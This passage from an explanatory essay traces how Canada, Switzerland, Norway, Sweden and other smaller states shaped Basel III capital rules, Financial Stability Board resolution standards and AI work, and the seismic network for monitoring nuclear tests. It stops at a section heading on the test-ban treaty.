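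Switzerland and Basel both set the minimum at 3 percent, but Basel did not necessarily borrow the figure from Switzerland, because the United States already had a 3 percent minimum for its soundest banks and a higher one for the rest. American supervisors had used unweighted ratios since the early 1980s, about as long as the Canadians. Volcker unsuccessfully proposed such a ratio to the governors in 1984. In 2006 Sheila Bair, who headed the American deposit insurer, publicly asked the Basel Committee to consider an international leverage ratio. Quaglia notes that when the United States wrote its Basel II rules in 2007, it kept its own leverage ratio alongside them.

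The adopted rule resembles the American one in counting only tier 1 capital and the Canadian one in including some commitments that do not appear among a bank's assets. Canada's long experience with such a rule and Switzerland's recent example of what happens without one probably made the American argument easier to accept. But the United States was a very large market, had the method just as early, and wanted it adopted. Canada also had an obvious commercial interest, since its banks already lived with a cap and an international one would cost them less than it would cost their French and German competitors.

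### Contingent capital

In the crisis, many governments put money into failing banks while the holders of those banks' subordinated bonds, which counted as tier 2 capital, lost nothing. Contingent capital is meant to prevent this. It is debt that turns into shares, or that the bank no longer has to repay, once a specified event occurs. If a bank with $25 million of equity and $10 million of convertible contingent capital loses $20 million, conversion raises its remaining equity from $5 million to $15 million without public money.

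The American economist Mark Flannery had already proposed a bond of this type in 2002, and the British bank Lloyds issued some in 2009. In 2010, Canada and Switzerland contributed two official designs, with different triggers.

In April 2010 Julie Dickson, head of Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), proposed that all subordinated debt and preferred shares should convert into common shares when the supervisor judged that the bank could no longer survive. The plan also suited the Canadian government, which was about to host a G20 summit and offered such contingent capital as an alternative to the bank tax that several European countries wanted. In August the Basel Committee published a very similar proposal for consultation, and it adopted the final version in January 2011. Under that version, any instrument other than common equity that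 an internationally active bank wants to count as capital must convert or lose its value when the authorities decide that the bank would otherwise fail or decide to put in public money. A country can achieve the same result by law instead of through the bond contract.

A Swiss commission of experts preferred a numerical trigger. In October 2010 it recommended that UBS and Credit Suisse hold total capital of 19 percent of risk-weighted assets, of which up to 9 points could be contingent bonds. Some would convert when common equity fell below 7 percent and the rest at 5 percent. The first type was meant to strengthen a bank well before it neared failure. Switzerland made this law but had less success in Basel. In 2011 the Committee set an additional requirement for the world's most important banks that they had to meet with common equity, and it let contingent bonds count only towards stricter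 national requirements.

Of the middle powers' positions on Basel III, Canada's proposal is therefore the closest to the adopted text. The dates fit, and both share the main design choice of leaving the decision to the supervisor. But Canada may not have had to persuade anyone. After the bank rescues, the American, British and German governments all wanted bondholders to share the losses, and the proposal offered a way to do this without new bankruptcy laws.

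The Credit Suisse crisis of March 2023 tested both designs. Depositors were withdrawing their money quickly, but the bank's common equity had been around 14 percent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, twice the level that would have set off the Swiss numerical trigger, so the bonds did not strengthen the bank in advance. On 19 March, as the government arranged a takeover by UBS with public support, the Swiss supervisor ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of contingent bonds. It relied on the provisions about state support and the bank's survival, which are much closer to the Canadian idea.

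Credit Suisse's shareholders still received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs, although shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything. Authorities in the European Union and Britain quickly said they would keep to the usual order. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the bond write-off had been unlawful because the conditions in the contracts had not been met, and the supervisor appealed. A trigger based on judgement lets a supervisor act while a bank's accounts still look healthy, but the supervisor may then have to defend that judgement in court for years.

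### Higher or lower minimums

The broadest dispute in 2010 was over how much capital to require. American, British and Swiss officials wanted more, while Germany and France, often with Italy and Japan, wanted less or a longer transition. In May the three main German parties jointly warned against a large increase because it might reduce lending to small and medium-sized firms. The compromise was 7 percent common equity, including the permanent buffer, and banks had until 2019 to reach it.

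Switzerland was on the same side as two dominant financial powers, so the outcome is weak evidence of its own influence. Its domestic rules are better evidence. Within weeks of the Basel agreement, the Swiss commission of experts recommended that the country's two big banks hold at least 10 percent common equity. Swiss officials evidently wanted higher capital requirements than they had obtained in Basel, and they could impose them only at home.

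Bank lobbying is a rival explanation for much of the text. The Institute of International Finance, the lobby that had helped shape Basel II, warned of severe damage to the economy. Quaglia compared the Committee's first draft of 2009 with the final accord and found that the Committee had accommodated some of the large international banks' requests. Smaller continental European banks wanted to keep counting hybrids (instruments that are partly debt and partly shares) as top-quality capital, to have lower risk weights for loans to small firms, and to avoid a leverage ratio, but they got none of this in Basel.

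*When Does Finance Win?* (Commain, 2022) traces 29 issues from the Committee's first proposals to the rules in force in Europe and compares the changes with what interest groups had asked for. Banks won important concessions, but the Committee also adopted several demanding new tools that they had strongly opposed. Well-organised collective action helped the banks succeed, but their success also depended on circumstances they did not control.

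This suggests that each explanation accounts for different parts of Basel III. Lobbying can explain low numbers and slow timetables, such as a leverage ratio of only 3 percent that did not become binding until 2018. It explains much less well why an international leverage ratio exists at all, since few large banks wanted one. Supervisors needed tools they could defend after a disaster, and they took several from countries that had already tried them.

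### Departures by the large markets

The Basel Committee reviews how its members apply the standards and publishes a grade for each. It judged Switzerland compliant with the main capital rules in 2013 and Canada in 2014. It rated the United States "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant" with core parts of the rules.

Quaglia attributes the American and European results to the kind of domestic pressure that had delayed Basel II in the United States. This time American community banks collected more than 14,000 signatures on a petition for an exemption, and over fifty senators wrote to the regulators on their behalf. The regulators eased the treatment of home mortgages and some older capital instruments for these banks. They also set a leverage requirement above Basel's for the eight largest banks, which objected.

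The European Union applied Basel III to all its banks, large and small, which gave far more of them a reason to object. Banking associations and business federations jointly argued that stricter rules would reduce lending to ordinary companies. The European Parliament lowered the risk weight for loans to small and medium-sized firms, a change that European banks had failed to get in Basel. It also added a cap on bankers' bonuses, which was not in the accord.

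Canada was long among the more faithful members in applying the Basel standards, but it departed from them on the output floor, which the Committee added in 2017. The floor limits how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models. Suppose a bank calculates risk-weighted assets of $600 million with its own models and $1,000 million with the standard method. With a floor of 67.5 percent, the bank must use $675 million, and with the final Basel floor of 72.5 percent, it must use $725 million. At a capital ratio of 8 percent, the higher floor requires the bank to hold $4 million more capital.

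Canada had moved early, and its floor was already at 67.5 percent in 2024. OSFI planned to raise it to 70 percent in 2025 and 72.5 percent in 2026, but in July 2024 it postponed both steps by a year to see what other countries would do. Investment Executive's *OSFI delays Basel capital rule change* noted that European regulators had just delayed some of their own reforms. In February 2025, OSFI's *Statement from the Superintendent of Financial Institutions* kept the floor at 67.5 percent "until further notice" and promised banks at least two years' warning before any increase. The United States had still not adopted the 2017 reforms by then, and Canadian banks compete directly with American ones.

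OSFI's *Backgrounder* to its 2026 capital guideline repeated the deferral. The OSFI *Capital Adequacy Requirements Guideline (2027)*, which took effect on 1 November 2026 for institutions whose financial year ends in October, revised the rules on credit risk, securitisation and market risk, partly to reduce what OSFI called unnecessary regulatory burden. Canada still meets the international timetable, which requires a floor of only 65 percent in 2026, but it will fall behind on 1 January 2027, when the requirement rises to 70 percent. Because OSFI has promised advance notice of any increase, even a decision taken in December 2026 could not raise the Canadian floor before the end of 2028.

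Canadians hold two of the most senior positions in the Basel system. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, chairs the body that oversees the Basel Committee. In March 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) named Ben Gully, then OSFI's deputy superintendent, as its next secretary general from August. These posts show that other members respect Canadian supervisors, but Canada still faced competitive pressure because the United States waited to apply Basel III.

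### Newer members and countries outside

Most countries that joined in 2009 valued membership more for its other benefits than for influence over the text. Walter, who spoke to current and former officials, found that many emerging-country members implicitly accept limited influence in return for what they learn from more experienced supervisors. Membership also gives reformers an argument to use at home, brings some prestige, and lets members watch how the large financial centres carry out their promises. China is a partial exception, since its officials see more chance of shaping the rules.

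This helps to explain why Basel has no rival. Emerging countries have set up their own institutions for development lending and emergency finance, where they wanted more control. A group of Asia-Pacific central banks proposed an alternative to the Committee during the Basel II talks, but nothing came of it. The newer members have also applied the rules fairly well. In May 2019, the nine emerging-country members had yet to start on about as many Basel standards, on average, as the United States, and fewer than Australia.

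Many poorer countries adopt the rules without a seat on the Basel Committee. Walter doubts that the market pressure Simmons described is strong. Investors and rating agencies pay little attention to the Basel ratios themselves, and finance ministry officials in emerging member countries told him that markets hardly noticed their progress. In his account, non-members expect the rules to make their banks more stable or more competitive, whether or not investors reward them for it.

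Adopting Basel III is also easier than it looks, because a country can choose which parts to adopt. The Committee has never clearly defined the "internationally active banks" for which it writes the standards, and the 2017 text mentions national discretion 22 times. Research that Walter cites found that developing countries often implement the rules shallowly and selectively. A ministry can announce that it has adopted Basel III while leaving out the parts its supervisors lack the staff to enforce, such as the approval of banks' own risk models.

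## The Financial Stability Board: chairs, peer reviews and rules for failing banks

Capital rules make a bank less likely to fail. The international rules for handling banks that fail anyway come mainly from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a network of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors that coordinates financial rules among the G20 and other financial centres. Swiss officials did some of the earliest work on these rules. The United States and Britain then agreed between themselves on a plan for winding up a global bank, and the FSB built its most demanding standard around it.

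### Members and seats

The FSB began as the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 group of large rich economies created in 1999 after a financial crisis in Asia. Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore joined later that year, and Switzerland joined in 2007. In April 2009 G20 leaders relaunched the Forum as the FSB, with a broader mandate and more members. They endorsed its charter that September, as The Global Treasurer's *G20 Endorses FSB's Charter to Promote Financial Stability* (2009) reported.

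The number of member countries and territories doubled from 12 to 24 when the remaining G20 countries and Spain joined. The European Union also has seats. Sweden, which has provided two of the last three chairs of the Basel Committee, is not a member. It takes part only through one of the six regional groups in which the FSB consults about 70 other jurisdictions.

Under the FSB's 2009 charter, the number of seats a member has in the Plenary, where all members meet, depends on the size of its economy, its financial markets and its national arrangements for financial stability. Canada has three seats, as many as the United States or China. Switzerland and the Netherlands have two each, and Singapore has one. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, the Plenary has 59 representatives from national and EU authorities and 14 from international bodies. It makes all decisions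 by consensus, so having more seats does not give a country more votes.

None of these decisions has legal force. The FSB's articles of association (FSB, 2013) also let members withdraw from any work that conflicts with their own laws or policies. Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury secretary, called the new body a fourth pillar of the world economic order, alongside the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. The political scientist Eric Helleiner argued in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014) that it had too little power to deserve that description.

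### From a gap to a peer review

Work on a new rule often begins in a standing committee that looks for weak points in the financial system and proposes action to the Plenary. A second standing committee, on supervision and regulation, works out what policy is needed and how it fits with other bodies' work. A working group of national officials then writes a draft with help from the secretariat, and the FSB usually publishes it for comment. Once the Plenary adopts the final text, members are expected to put it into their own law, and a third committee checks whether they have.

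The secretariat has only 40 people, most of them on secondment from member authorities, so a small country can cheaply place a specialist among the staff who do the drafting.

FSB members must undergo peer reviews. Some reviews cover a single country, while others compare all members on one subject. Officials from other members send out a questionnaire and write a report, which the third committee discusses before the FSB publishes it. A 2024 review of Switzerland, for example, recommended giving the Swiss supervisor stronger powers to intervene early in a troubled bank. The FSB also publishes tables showing which reforms each jurisdiction has adopted.

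The FSB's only penalty is publicity. In 2011 it named two countries, Libya and Venezuela, as uncooperative on international standards for sharing supervisory information. Neither was a member or an important financial centre. Large members have had less to fear. Quaglia notes that the FSB, the International Monetary Fund and the Basel Committee all monitor compliance with the Basel accords, but this monitoring did not prevent the American and European departures from them.

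As G20 president in 2025, South Africa asked for a review of how the FSB monitors its members. Randal Quarles, a former chair of the FSB and vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, led it. His interim report, the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), found "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years", despite fifteen years of monitoring. A country holding the rotating presidency can put a subject on the agenda even if its market is small, but it cannot make the others act on the findings.

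### The Key Attributes

When an ordinary company becomes insolvent, a court can freeze its payments while it decides who gets what. A large bank cannot stop paying for long without endangering its depositors and other banks, so in 2008 most governments used public money to keep failing banks running. Resolution is the alternative to both insolvency proceedings and bailouts. An authority takes control of the bank, keeps its essential services running and makes shareholders and creditors bear the losses.

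Banks with offices in several countries are especially hard to resolve when they fail. In September 2008, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to rescue Fortis jointly, as the bank was active in all three. The plan collapsed within a week, and the Dutch state bought the Dutch parts of the bank.

The Basel Committee already had a working group on such failures, co-chaired by Eva Hüpkes of the Swiss supervisor and Michael Krimminger of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the American agency that winds up failed banks. The group made ten recommendations in March 2010. They included giving an authority in every country the power to resolve a bank, writing plans in advance for each large bank's failure, and improving how home and host countries share information. Hüpkes later worked on resolution in the FSB secretariat.

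The G20 had asked the FSB to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". A steering group under Paul Tucker, deputy governor of the Bank of England, prepared the text, and the FSB published a draft in July 2011. The Plenary adopted the *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* that October, and G20 leaders endorsed them in November. Under their twelve headings, each country should have an authority that can

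- replace a failing bank's managers,
- sell the bank or move its business to a temporary "bridge" bank,
- cancel its debts or turn them into shares, which is called bail-in.

No creditor should end up worse off than in an ordinary liquidation. For each global bank, the home authority and the main foreign ones form a crisis management group and agree on a plan.

Much of the earlier 2010 report reappears in this text, which suggests Swiss influence. But an American co-chaired the group, and neither the United States nor Britain needed a Swiss official to persuade it, because both had already acted. The FDIC had been selling failed banks and running bridge banks for decades, and the United States extended similar powers to cover large financial groups in July 2010. Britain had passed a resolution law in February 2009.

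Bail-in was newer and was not among the ten recommendations. Paul Calello and Wilson Ervin, two senior executives of Credit Suisse, made the best-known early case for it in The Economist in January 2010, so the idea's Swiss connection is through a bank, not the state. Canada's proposal for convertible bonds, made that April, worked in a similar way but relied on the bond contract. Canada did not pass a bail-in law for its largest banks until 2016. The Netherlands legislated in 2012, and the following year it nationalised the bank SNS Reaal, leaving shareholders and subordinated bondholders with nothing. The Dutch case gave other countries an early example of imposing losses on bondholders, but came too late to influence the Key Attributes.

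### Loss-absorbing capacity

A power to turn a failing bank's debt into shares works only if the bank has enough suitable debt. Deposits are poorly suited, because depositors who fear a conversion withdraw their money. Regulators therefore had to decide how many long-term bonds a global bank should have and which company in the group should issue them.

In a joint paper in December 2012, the Bank of England and the FDIC proposed taking control only of the parent company at the top of a failing group. The parent's shareholders and bondholders would absorb the whole group's losses, while the subsidiaries in London, New York and elsewhere stayed open. Foreign authorities would then have less reason to seize the local subsidiaries, as the Dutch had done with Fortis. The Swiss supervisor published its own preference for this strategy in August 2013.

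In September 2013 G20 leaders asked the FSB to propose how much debt global banks needed. In a November 2014 draft, the FSB proposed a range of 16 to 20 percent of risk-weighted assets. The final standard for total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), adopted a year later, required 16 percent from 2019 and 18 percent from 2022. A second test, modelled on the leverage ratio, required 6 percent of total exposure, later rising to 6.75 percent.

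Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $500 billion and a total exposure of $1,200 billion. Leaving capital buffers aside, its funds for absorbing losses must be at least the larger of $90 billion (18 percent of $500 billion) and $81 billion (6.75 percent of $1,200 billion). It meets this requirement with $40 billion of share capital and $50 billion of long-term bonds. If it then loses $55 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the bondholders lose $15 billion. The authority converts the bondholders' remaining $35 billion into new shares, so the bank can reopen without public money and with capital worth 7 percent of its original risk-weighted assets.

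The exceptions in the standard mostly suited large countries. Banks from emerging economies, which at the time meant four Chinese banks, had until 2025 to reach the first level and until 2028 to reach the second. Japanese banks could count part of an industry-financed deposit insurance fund toward the requirement. Switzerland required more of its banks than the FSB did. In October 2015, shortly before the FSB's final text, the Swiss government announced a requirement of about 10 percent of total exposure, including buffers, for its two big banks. The United States settled on 9.5 percent on the same basis, so Switzerland was again on the same side as a dominant market.

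As with the 1988 accord, the United States and Britain settled the design first, but there is little sign that they had to threaten other countries this time. Countries that were home or host to global banks needed a plan in case those banks failed, and most had no better plan than the American and British one.

The standard had its hardest test in Switzerland in March 2023. The authorities had a plan ready for Credit Suisse under which they could have turned tens of billions of francs of its bonds into shares, a step known as a bail-in, but they arranged a takeover by UBS instead. An FSB review that October upheld the framework but found practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of applying a bail-in to bonds sold under foreign securities laws. It is still uncertain whether a government will use the method on a global bank in a panic.

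Most members now have the basic laws. The FSB described progress as "evident but uneven", as quoted in PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*. The Quarles report listed missing legal powers, incomplete arrangements for funding a bank in resolution and slow preparations for bail-in. Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026) reports that a peer review in October 2026 found gaps in public backstops, the temporary funding that keeps a bank going while an authority resolves it. Andrea Enria, formerly the euro area's chief bank supervisor, is leading a wider review of the FSB's crisis work. In November 2026 the Plenary heard an interim report from his group and agreed to strengthen the role of the Key Attributes, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026).

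### Carney, Knot and the limits of the chair

The chair runs the Plenary, oversees the secretariat and speaks for the FSB in public. Mark Carney became chair in November 2011, while he was governor of the Bank of Canada. The Plenary had adopted the Key Attributes a month earlier under his Italian predecessor, Mario Draghi. Carney became governor of the Bank of England in July 2013, so for more than five of his seven years as chair he led the central bank of a dominant financial market.

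The loss-absorbing standard is weak evidence of what a Canadian chair can do. Carney made it a priority and kept it to a short timetable, but the Bank of England had helped write the underlying plan before he joined, and the Americans also wanted the standard.

His work on climate risk shows more of his own influence. In December 2015, after the G20 asked the FSB to look at the subject, he set up a task force of companies and investors under Michael Bloomberg to decide what firms should disclose about their exposure to climate change. The task force reported in 2017. Its work required no legislation, and the companies did most of it. Britain and Switzerland, among others, later made such disclosures compulsory for large firms. The American securities regulator adopted a narrower rule in 2024, suspended it within weeks and gave up defending it in court a year later. A chair could start the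 project and choose who ran it, but could not get the United States, the largest capital market, to require the same disclosures.

Klaas Knot, president of the Dutch central bank, became chair of the Financial Stability Board partly through a bargain. In November 2018 the members appointed Randal Quarles, then at the Federal Reserve, as chair for three years and named Knot as his deputy and successor. Knot served as chair from December 2021 until mid-2025, when Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, took over.

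Under Knot, the FSB agreed on recommendations for crypto-assets in July 2023, including stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency. It also prepared recommendations on borrowing by investment funds and other non-banks. A peer review in October 2025 found that members had made progress on crypto-assets generally but were slow to regulate global stablecoins, and that differences between their rules let firms choose the laxest jurisdiction. Knot could get recommendations adopted, but he could not make members carry them out. Neither could his American predecessor, so the cause is probably that the recommendations have no legal force, rather than the chair's nationality.

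### China and shadow banking

Consensus gives every member a chance to dispute how the FSB understands a problem. *From Shadow Banking to Digital Financial Inclusion* (Knaack and Gruin, 2021) describes one such dispute, over lending by firms that are not banks, as an epistemic contest in which members argued over what the activity was and whose knowledge of it counted.

American and European regulators had seen this kind of lending spread the crisis of 2008, and the FSB at first treated "shadow banking" mainly as a danger. In China, much of it went to small firms and households that the large state banks neglected, and online payment and lending companies were growing quickly. In 2016, when China held the G20 presidency, G20 leaders endorsed principles for digital financial inclusion, which means using phones and the internet to bring financial services to people who lack them. In 2018 the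 FSB replaced the term "shadow banking" with "non-bank financial intermediation".

How much China contributed to the change in name is uncertain, because fund managers in the West had disliked the old term for years, and the FSB said that the substance of its work would stay the same. The Chinese government itself cracked down on much of this lending from about 2017. The case shows that newer members can challenge how the FSB sees a problem, but it does not show that a smaller country could have done so, because China had a very large market as well as unusual experience.

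### Artificial intelligence in 2026

The FSB studied AI in finance in 2017 and again in 2024. The subject became urgent in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, including software that banks depend on. Most of the world's central banks could not examine the model.

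On 18 May Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic was going to brief FSB members on weaknesses in the financial system that the model had identified. Bailey had asked for the briefing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) also says Anthropic had reportedly agreed to it. The FSB's published account of its 1 June Plenary does not mention a briefing, so the public evidence shows only that one was planned. The plan depended on Anthropic's consent because the FSB cannot require AI companies to provide information.

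The FSB (2026) reported that members at that meeting worried that powerful new models could sharply increase cyber risk, and that banks might cause new problems if they rushed to repair their software. Nine days later, the FSB (2026) published a draft of twelve "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. The practices cover the duties of boards and senior managers, risk control while developing and using AI systems, and dependence on outside suppliers.

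Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, headed the group that worked on this text. The Authority had published principles for AI in finance in 2018 and proposed detailed guidelines for risk management in November 2025, so it had relevant experience well before the FSB's draft. Singapore's specialists could influence how the text dealt with its subject, but the United States, the largest member, had chosen that subject when it requested the practices as G20 president. The group also answered to a committee chaired by Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve.

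The resulting practices also impose few demands. The FSB wrote that it did not intend them as an international standard and had not designed them for the recent risks from frontier models, although some of the practices would help with those risks. It published the final version in October.

Bailey went further in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August. He called cyber risk the most immediate concern and, as Seers reported for Reuters, warned that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. He asked governments to make supporting safe release a priority. The FSB (2026) said only that it was considering what it could do within its mandate and expertise. That mandate covers the banks that use a model and their supervisors, but not the company that decides when to release it.

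In November the Plenary concluded that advanced models had increased the risks to the financial system and made AI one of its priorities for 2027, 日本時事新聞 reported. Members discussed further work on AI-related fraud and on keeping financial services running through a disruption. They also discussed whether to update the FSB's earlier publications, and worried about the debt that companies are taking on to invest in AI. The FSB plans to publish its work programme in early 2027, when Britain will hold the G20 presidency as well as the FSB chair.

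## Nuclear-test monitoring: the Swedish-led Group of Scientific Experts

For twenty years, Swedes chaired the Group of Scientific Experts, the international group that designed and tried out a system for detecting secret nuclear explosions, and a Norwegian was its secretary. Neither Sweden nor Norway had nuclear weapons. The dominant powers in the test-ban talks were the states that did, above all the United States and the Soviet Union, because a ban without them would have achieved little, whereas in banking a large state can press others to accept a rule by controlling access to its market. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted much of the group's system, but the treaty has still not entered into force.

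### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They kept testing underground, where rock usually traps the radioactive debris and the main evidence of an explosion is that the ground shakes. Thousands of earthquakes a year also shake the ground, but they differ from explosions in measurable ways. Many start far deeper than anyone can bury a bomb. An explosion also pushes rock outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake blocks of rock slide past each other. This sliding produces stronger surface waves, which travel slowly along the ground, than an explosion with equally strong P waves, the fast waves that arrive first. These differences are hard to see when the signal is weak.

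The nuclear powers disagreed about how weak a signal they could recognise. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian member of the expert group, gives an early example. In 1957 the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton device under the Nevada desert (one kiloton equals 1,000 tonnes of conventional explosive). American officials first said that instruments had detected the explosion no more than 400 km away, then raised the figure to 3,700 km when seismologists protested.

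The following year, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, which would identify 90 percent of earthquakes that were as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year and the Americans about 100, a large difference for a government that did not want foreign inspectors on its territory.

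The United States then paid for most of the research. By 1970 it had spent about $450 million, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, and had set up 125 standard stations in more than 60 countries.

### Why Sweden and Norway had standing

Norway's expertise began with some of this American money. In 1968 the United States agreed to pay for building and running a very large array of linked seismometers in south-eastern Norway, where the geology was good for recording Soviet tests. The Norwegian research institute NORSAR operated the array, which had 22 clusters of seismometers in an area 110 km across.

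Arrays make weak signals easier to see. Suppose each of N sensors records a signal of strength s and random noise of typical strength n. A computer shifts the recordings in time so that a wave from a chosen direction lines up, and adds them together. The signals add up to N × s, but the noise partly cancels out and grows only to √N × n. The new ratio of signal to noise is

(N × s) ÷ (√N × n) = √N × (s ÷ n)

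With 25 sensors, the signal stands out five times more clearly than with one.

In 1976 the American sponsor, a research agency of the Department of Defense, lost interest in large arrays and cut this one to seven clusters. NORSAR's scientists used some of the spare instruments to test a much smaller design. The final version, opened in 1985, had 25 sensors in a circle about 3 km across and could locate a nearby event without data from other stations. The array gives the direction a wave came from, and the delay between fast and slow waves gives the distance. If fast waves travel at 8 km per second and slow ones at 3.5, a delay of 96 seconds puts the source about 600 km away. In an early trial with only six sensors, half the locations were within 30 km of those calculated from all the Nordic stations, though the Nordic calculations often had errors as large as that themselves.

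Finland, Germany and other countries copied the design. The 1958 British plan had already included small arrays of about ten sensors at every post, so Norway's main advance was automating the analysis. The Americans also paid for the Norwegian work and contributed to the design.

Norwegian data also helped with a dispute between the superpowers. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some Americans later suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Part of the problem was that rock under Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's energy than rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. In 1986 the American seismologist Otto Nuttli proposed measuring a slower type of wave than the P wave. NORSAR applied the idea to years of its digital recordings and found that P-wave estimates were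 too high for explosions in the southern part of the Soviet site. When the two countries jointly measured an explosion there in 1988, the Norwegian estimate, made from about 4,000 km away, was consistent with the limit.

A review of the NORSAR book by the Peace Research Institute Oslo adds that when researchers compared the array's recordings with official test records after the Cold War, "NORSAR had them all". However, NORSAR's published bulletin omitted a nuclear explosion of a third of a kiloton that Soviet engineers set off in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979. The array's automatic detector had registered the explosion, but an analyst left it out, and NORSAR went back to look for it only after a Russian newspaper reported it in 1992.

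Sweden had its own seismic array at Hagfors, run by its defence research establishment, which had studied nuclear weapons before the country decided not to build them. In 1969 a peace research institute in Stockholm published a study by seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. The seismologists thought that 50 to 100 good stations could monitor underground tests, though small explosions would be difficult to detect. Sweden belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact. Norway also had an array, but it was American-funded and Norway was in NATO, so the Soviet Union would probably have found a Norwegian proposal harder to accept.

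### A standing group with a narrow task

Experts met again at the Geneva disarmament conference in July 1973 and exchanged papers. Two young Swedish researchers in the field, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. Sweden proposed the group to the conference in March 1976, with an example of a possible network, and the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts that July.

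The group's task was to specify a network of seismic stations, a way of sending the data and the centres that would process it. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until he died in 1982, and Dahlman chaired it from 1983 until it ended in 1996. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was scientific secretary throughout, although Norway was not a full member of the conference. American experts attended the first session, and Soviet and British experts joined later.

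The group needed unanimous agreement on every report and procedure, and it avoided the most sensitive question, which was whether an event was a nuclear explosion. It worked on collecting data and locating events, and left that judgment to each government. As late as 1991, the group reported to the Conference on Disarmament that it had not yet addressed how to identify the source of a signal.

Nearly all accounts of the group come from its members. Ringdal and colleagues call their book "our version of the story", and Mykkeltveit, who co-wrote the book, also reviewed Console's text, so the two histories are not independent. Reports written at the time are better evidence, and they are quite open about what went wrong.

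### Three technical tests

The group's first report, in March 1978, described a system of more than fifty observatories. Each would routinely send a short list of readings for every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only on request. The group then tried out the system in three worldwide tests. Several countries followed one procedure and compared results, as countries do today in joint tests of AI models.

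| | 1984 | 1991 | From 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | 42 days of data | Five years |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 127 (January 1996) |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 45 (January 1996) |
| Data | Readings | Readings and parts of recordings | Continuous recordings from the main stations |
| Data centres | 3 | 4 | 1 |

In a 1984 test, stations sent their readings over the telex-based network that weather services use, and centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, located each event. Ringdal and colleagues write that the test provided valuable experience but revealed a need for better equipment and more standardisation. Foreign experts also could not check a list of readings against the signal itself.

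Exchanging the recordings on a large scale depended on Moscow. The Soviet Union and its allies had wanted to proceed in small steps, but in July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador in Geneva supported much wider use of digital recordings. The group redesigned the system around these recordings and published the new concept in March 1989.

The second test, in spring 1991, had centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington. Stations in 27 countries sent more than 80,000 pieces of recordings. The communication links mostly worked well, and the recordings improved the lists of events, especially the estimates of depth. But the group also reported serious problems:

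- About 20 percent of the readings arrived after the deadline.
- Analysts could not match more than half of the readings to any event.
- Final bulletins, due after seven days, were generally a day or two late and in a few cases more than two weeks late.
- All four centres had reported only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins.
- About half of the stations were in or near Europe, where they recorded large numbers of quarry blasts, while Africa and South America had few.

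Having four centres was politically useful, since neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis, but it was a technical burden. North and Stead, who worked for the American contractor that ran the next centre, write in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that the four sets of results were very hard to reconcile and that a major conclusion was to have only one centre. They add that rapid political change then removed old objections to sending continuous data in real time.

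For the third test, the group therefore chose a single centre, in Arlington. Primary stations sent it all their data continuously. The centre used these data to find and roughly locate events, then requested recordings from auxiliary stations to improve the locations. Full operation began on 1 January 1995, and the centre issued a bulletin within 48 hours of the end of each day. Norway had never been able to afford a data centre, but the United States paid for this one, which had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year.

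The centre's software had to work out which of thousands of signals from different stations came from the same event. The usual method starts with a guess at the location and tests combinations of signals against it. In 1989 NORSAR developed an alternative, which covers the map with a grid. For each point on the grid, the computer calculates when waves from there would reach each station, and it registers an event when enough of the recorded signals fit. North and Stead's chronology shows that an extended version of this method replaced an earlier program at the Arlington centre only in March 1996, although Ringdal and colleagues suggest that the centre used it from the start. The software that the centre later handed over included the extended version.

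The results were better than in 1991 but still uneven. After the first year, Ringdal (1996) wrote in *Monitoring a CTBT* that recruiting countries had been harder and much slower than expected, and that many conclusions applied only to regions with enough stations. The group wanted to locate events to within an area of 1,000 square kilometres, the largest the treaty would later allow for an inspection, but considerable work remained before it could do so on every continent. A database failure in May 1995 left a week without a bulletin. Over five years, the centre's bulletins listed 99,212 events. By 2000 its analysts were still rejecting about half of the events the software proposed, and adding by hand about a tenth of those in the final list.

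### From the third test to the treaty

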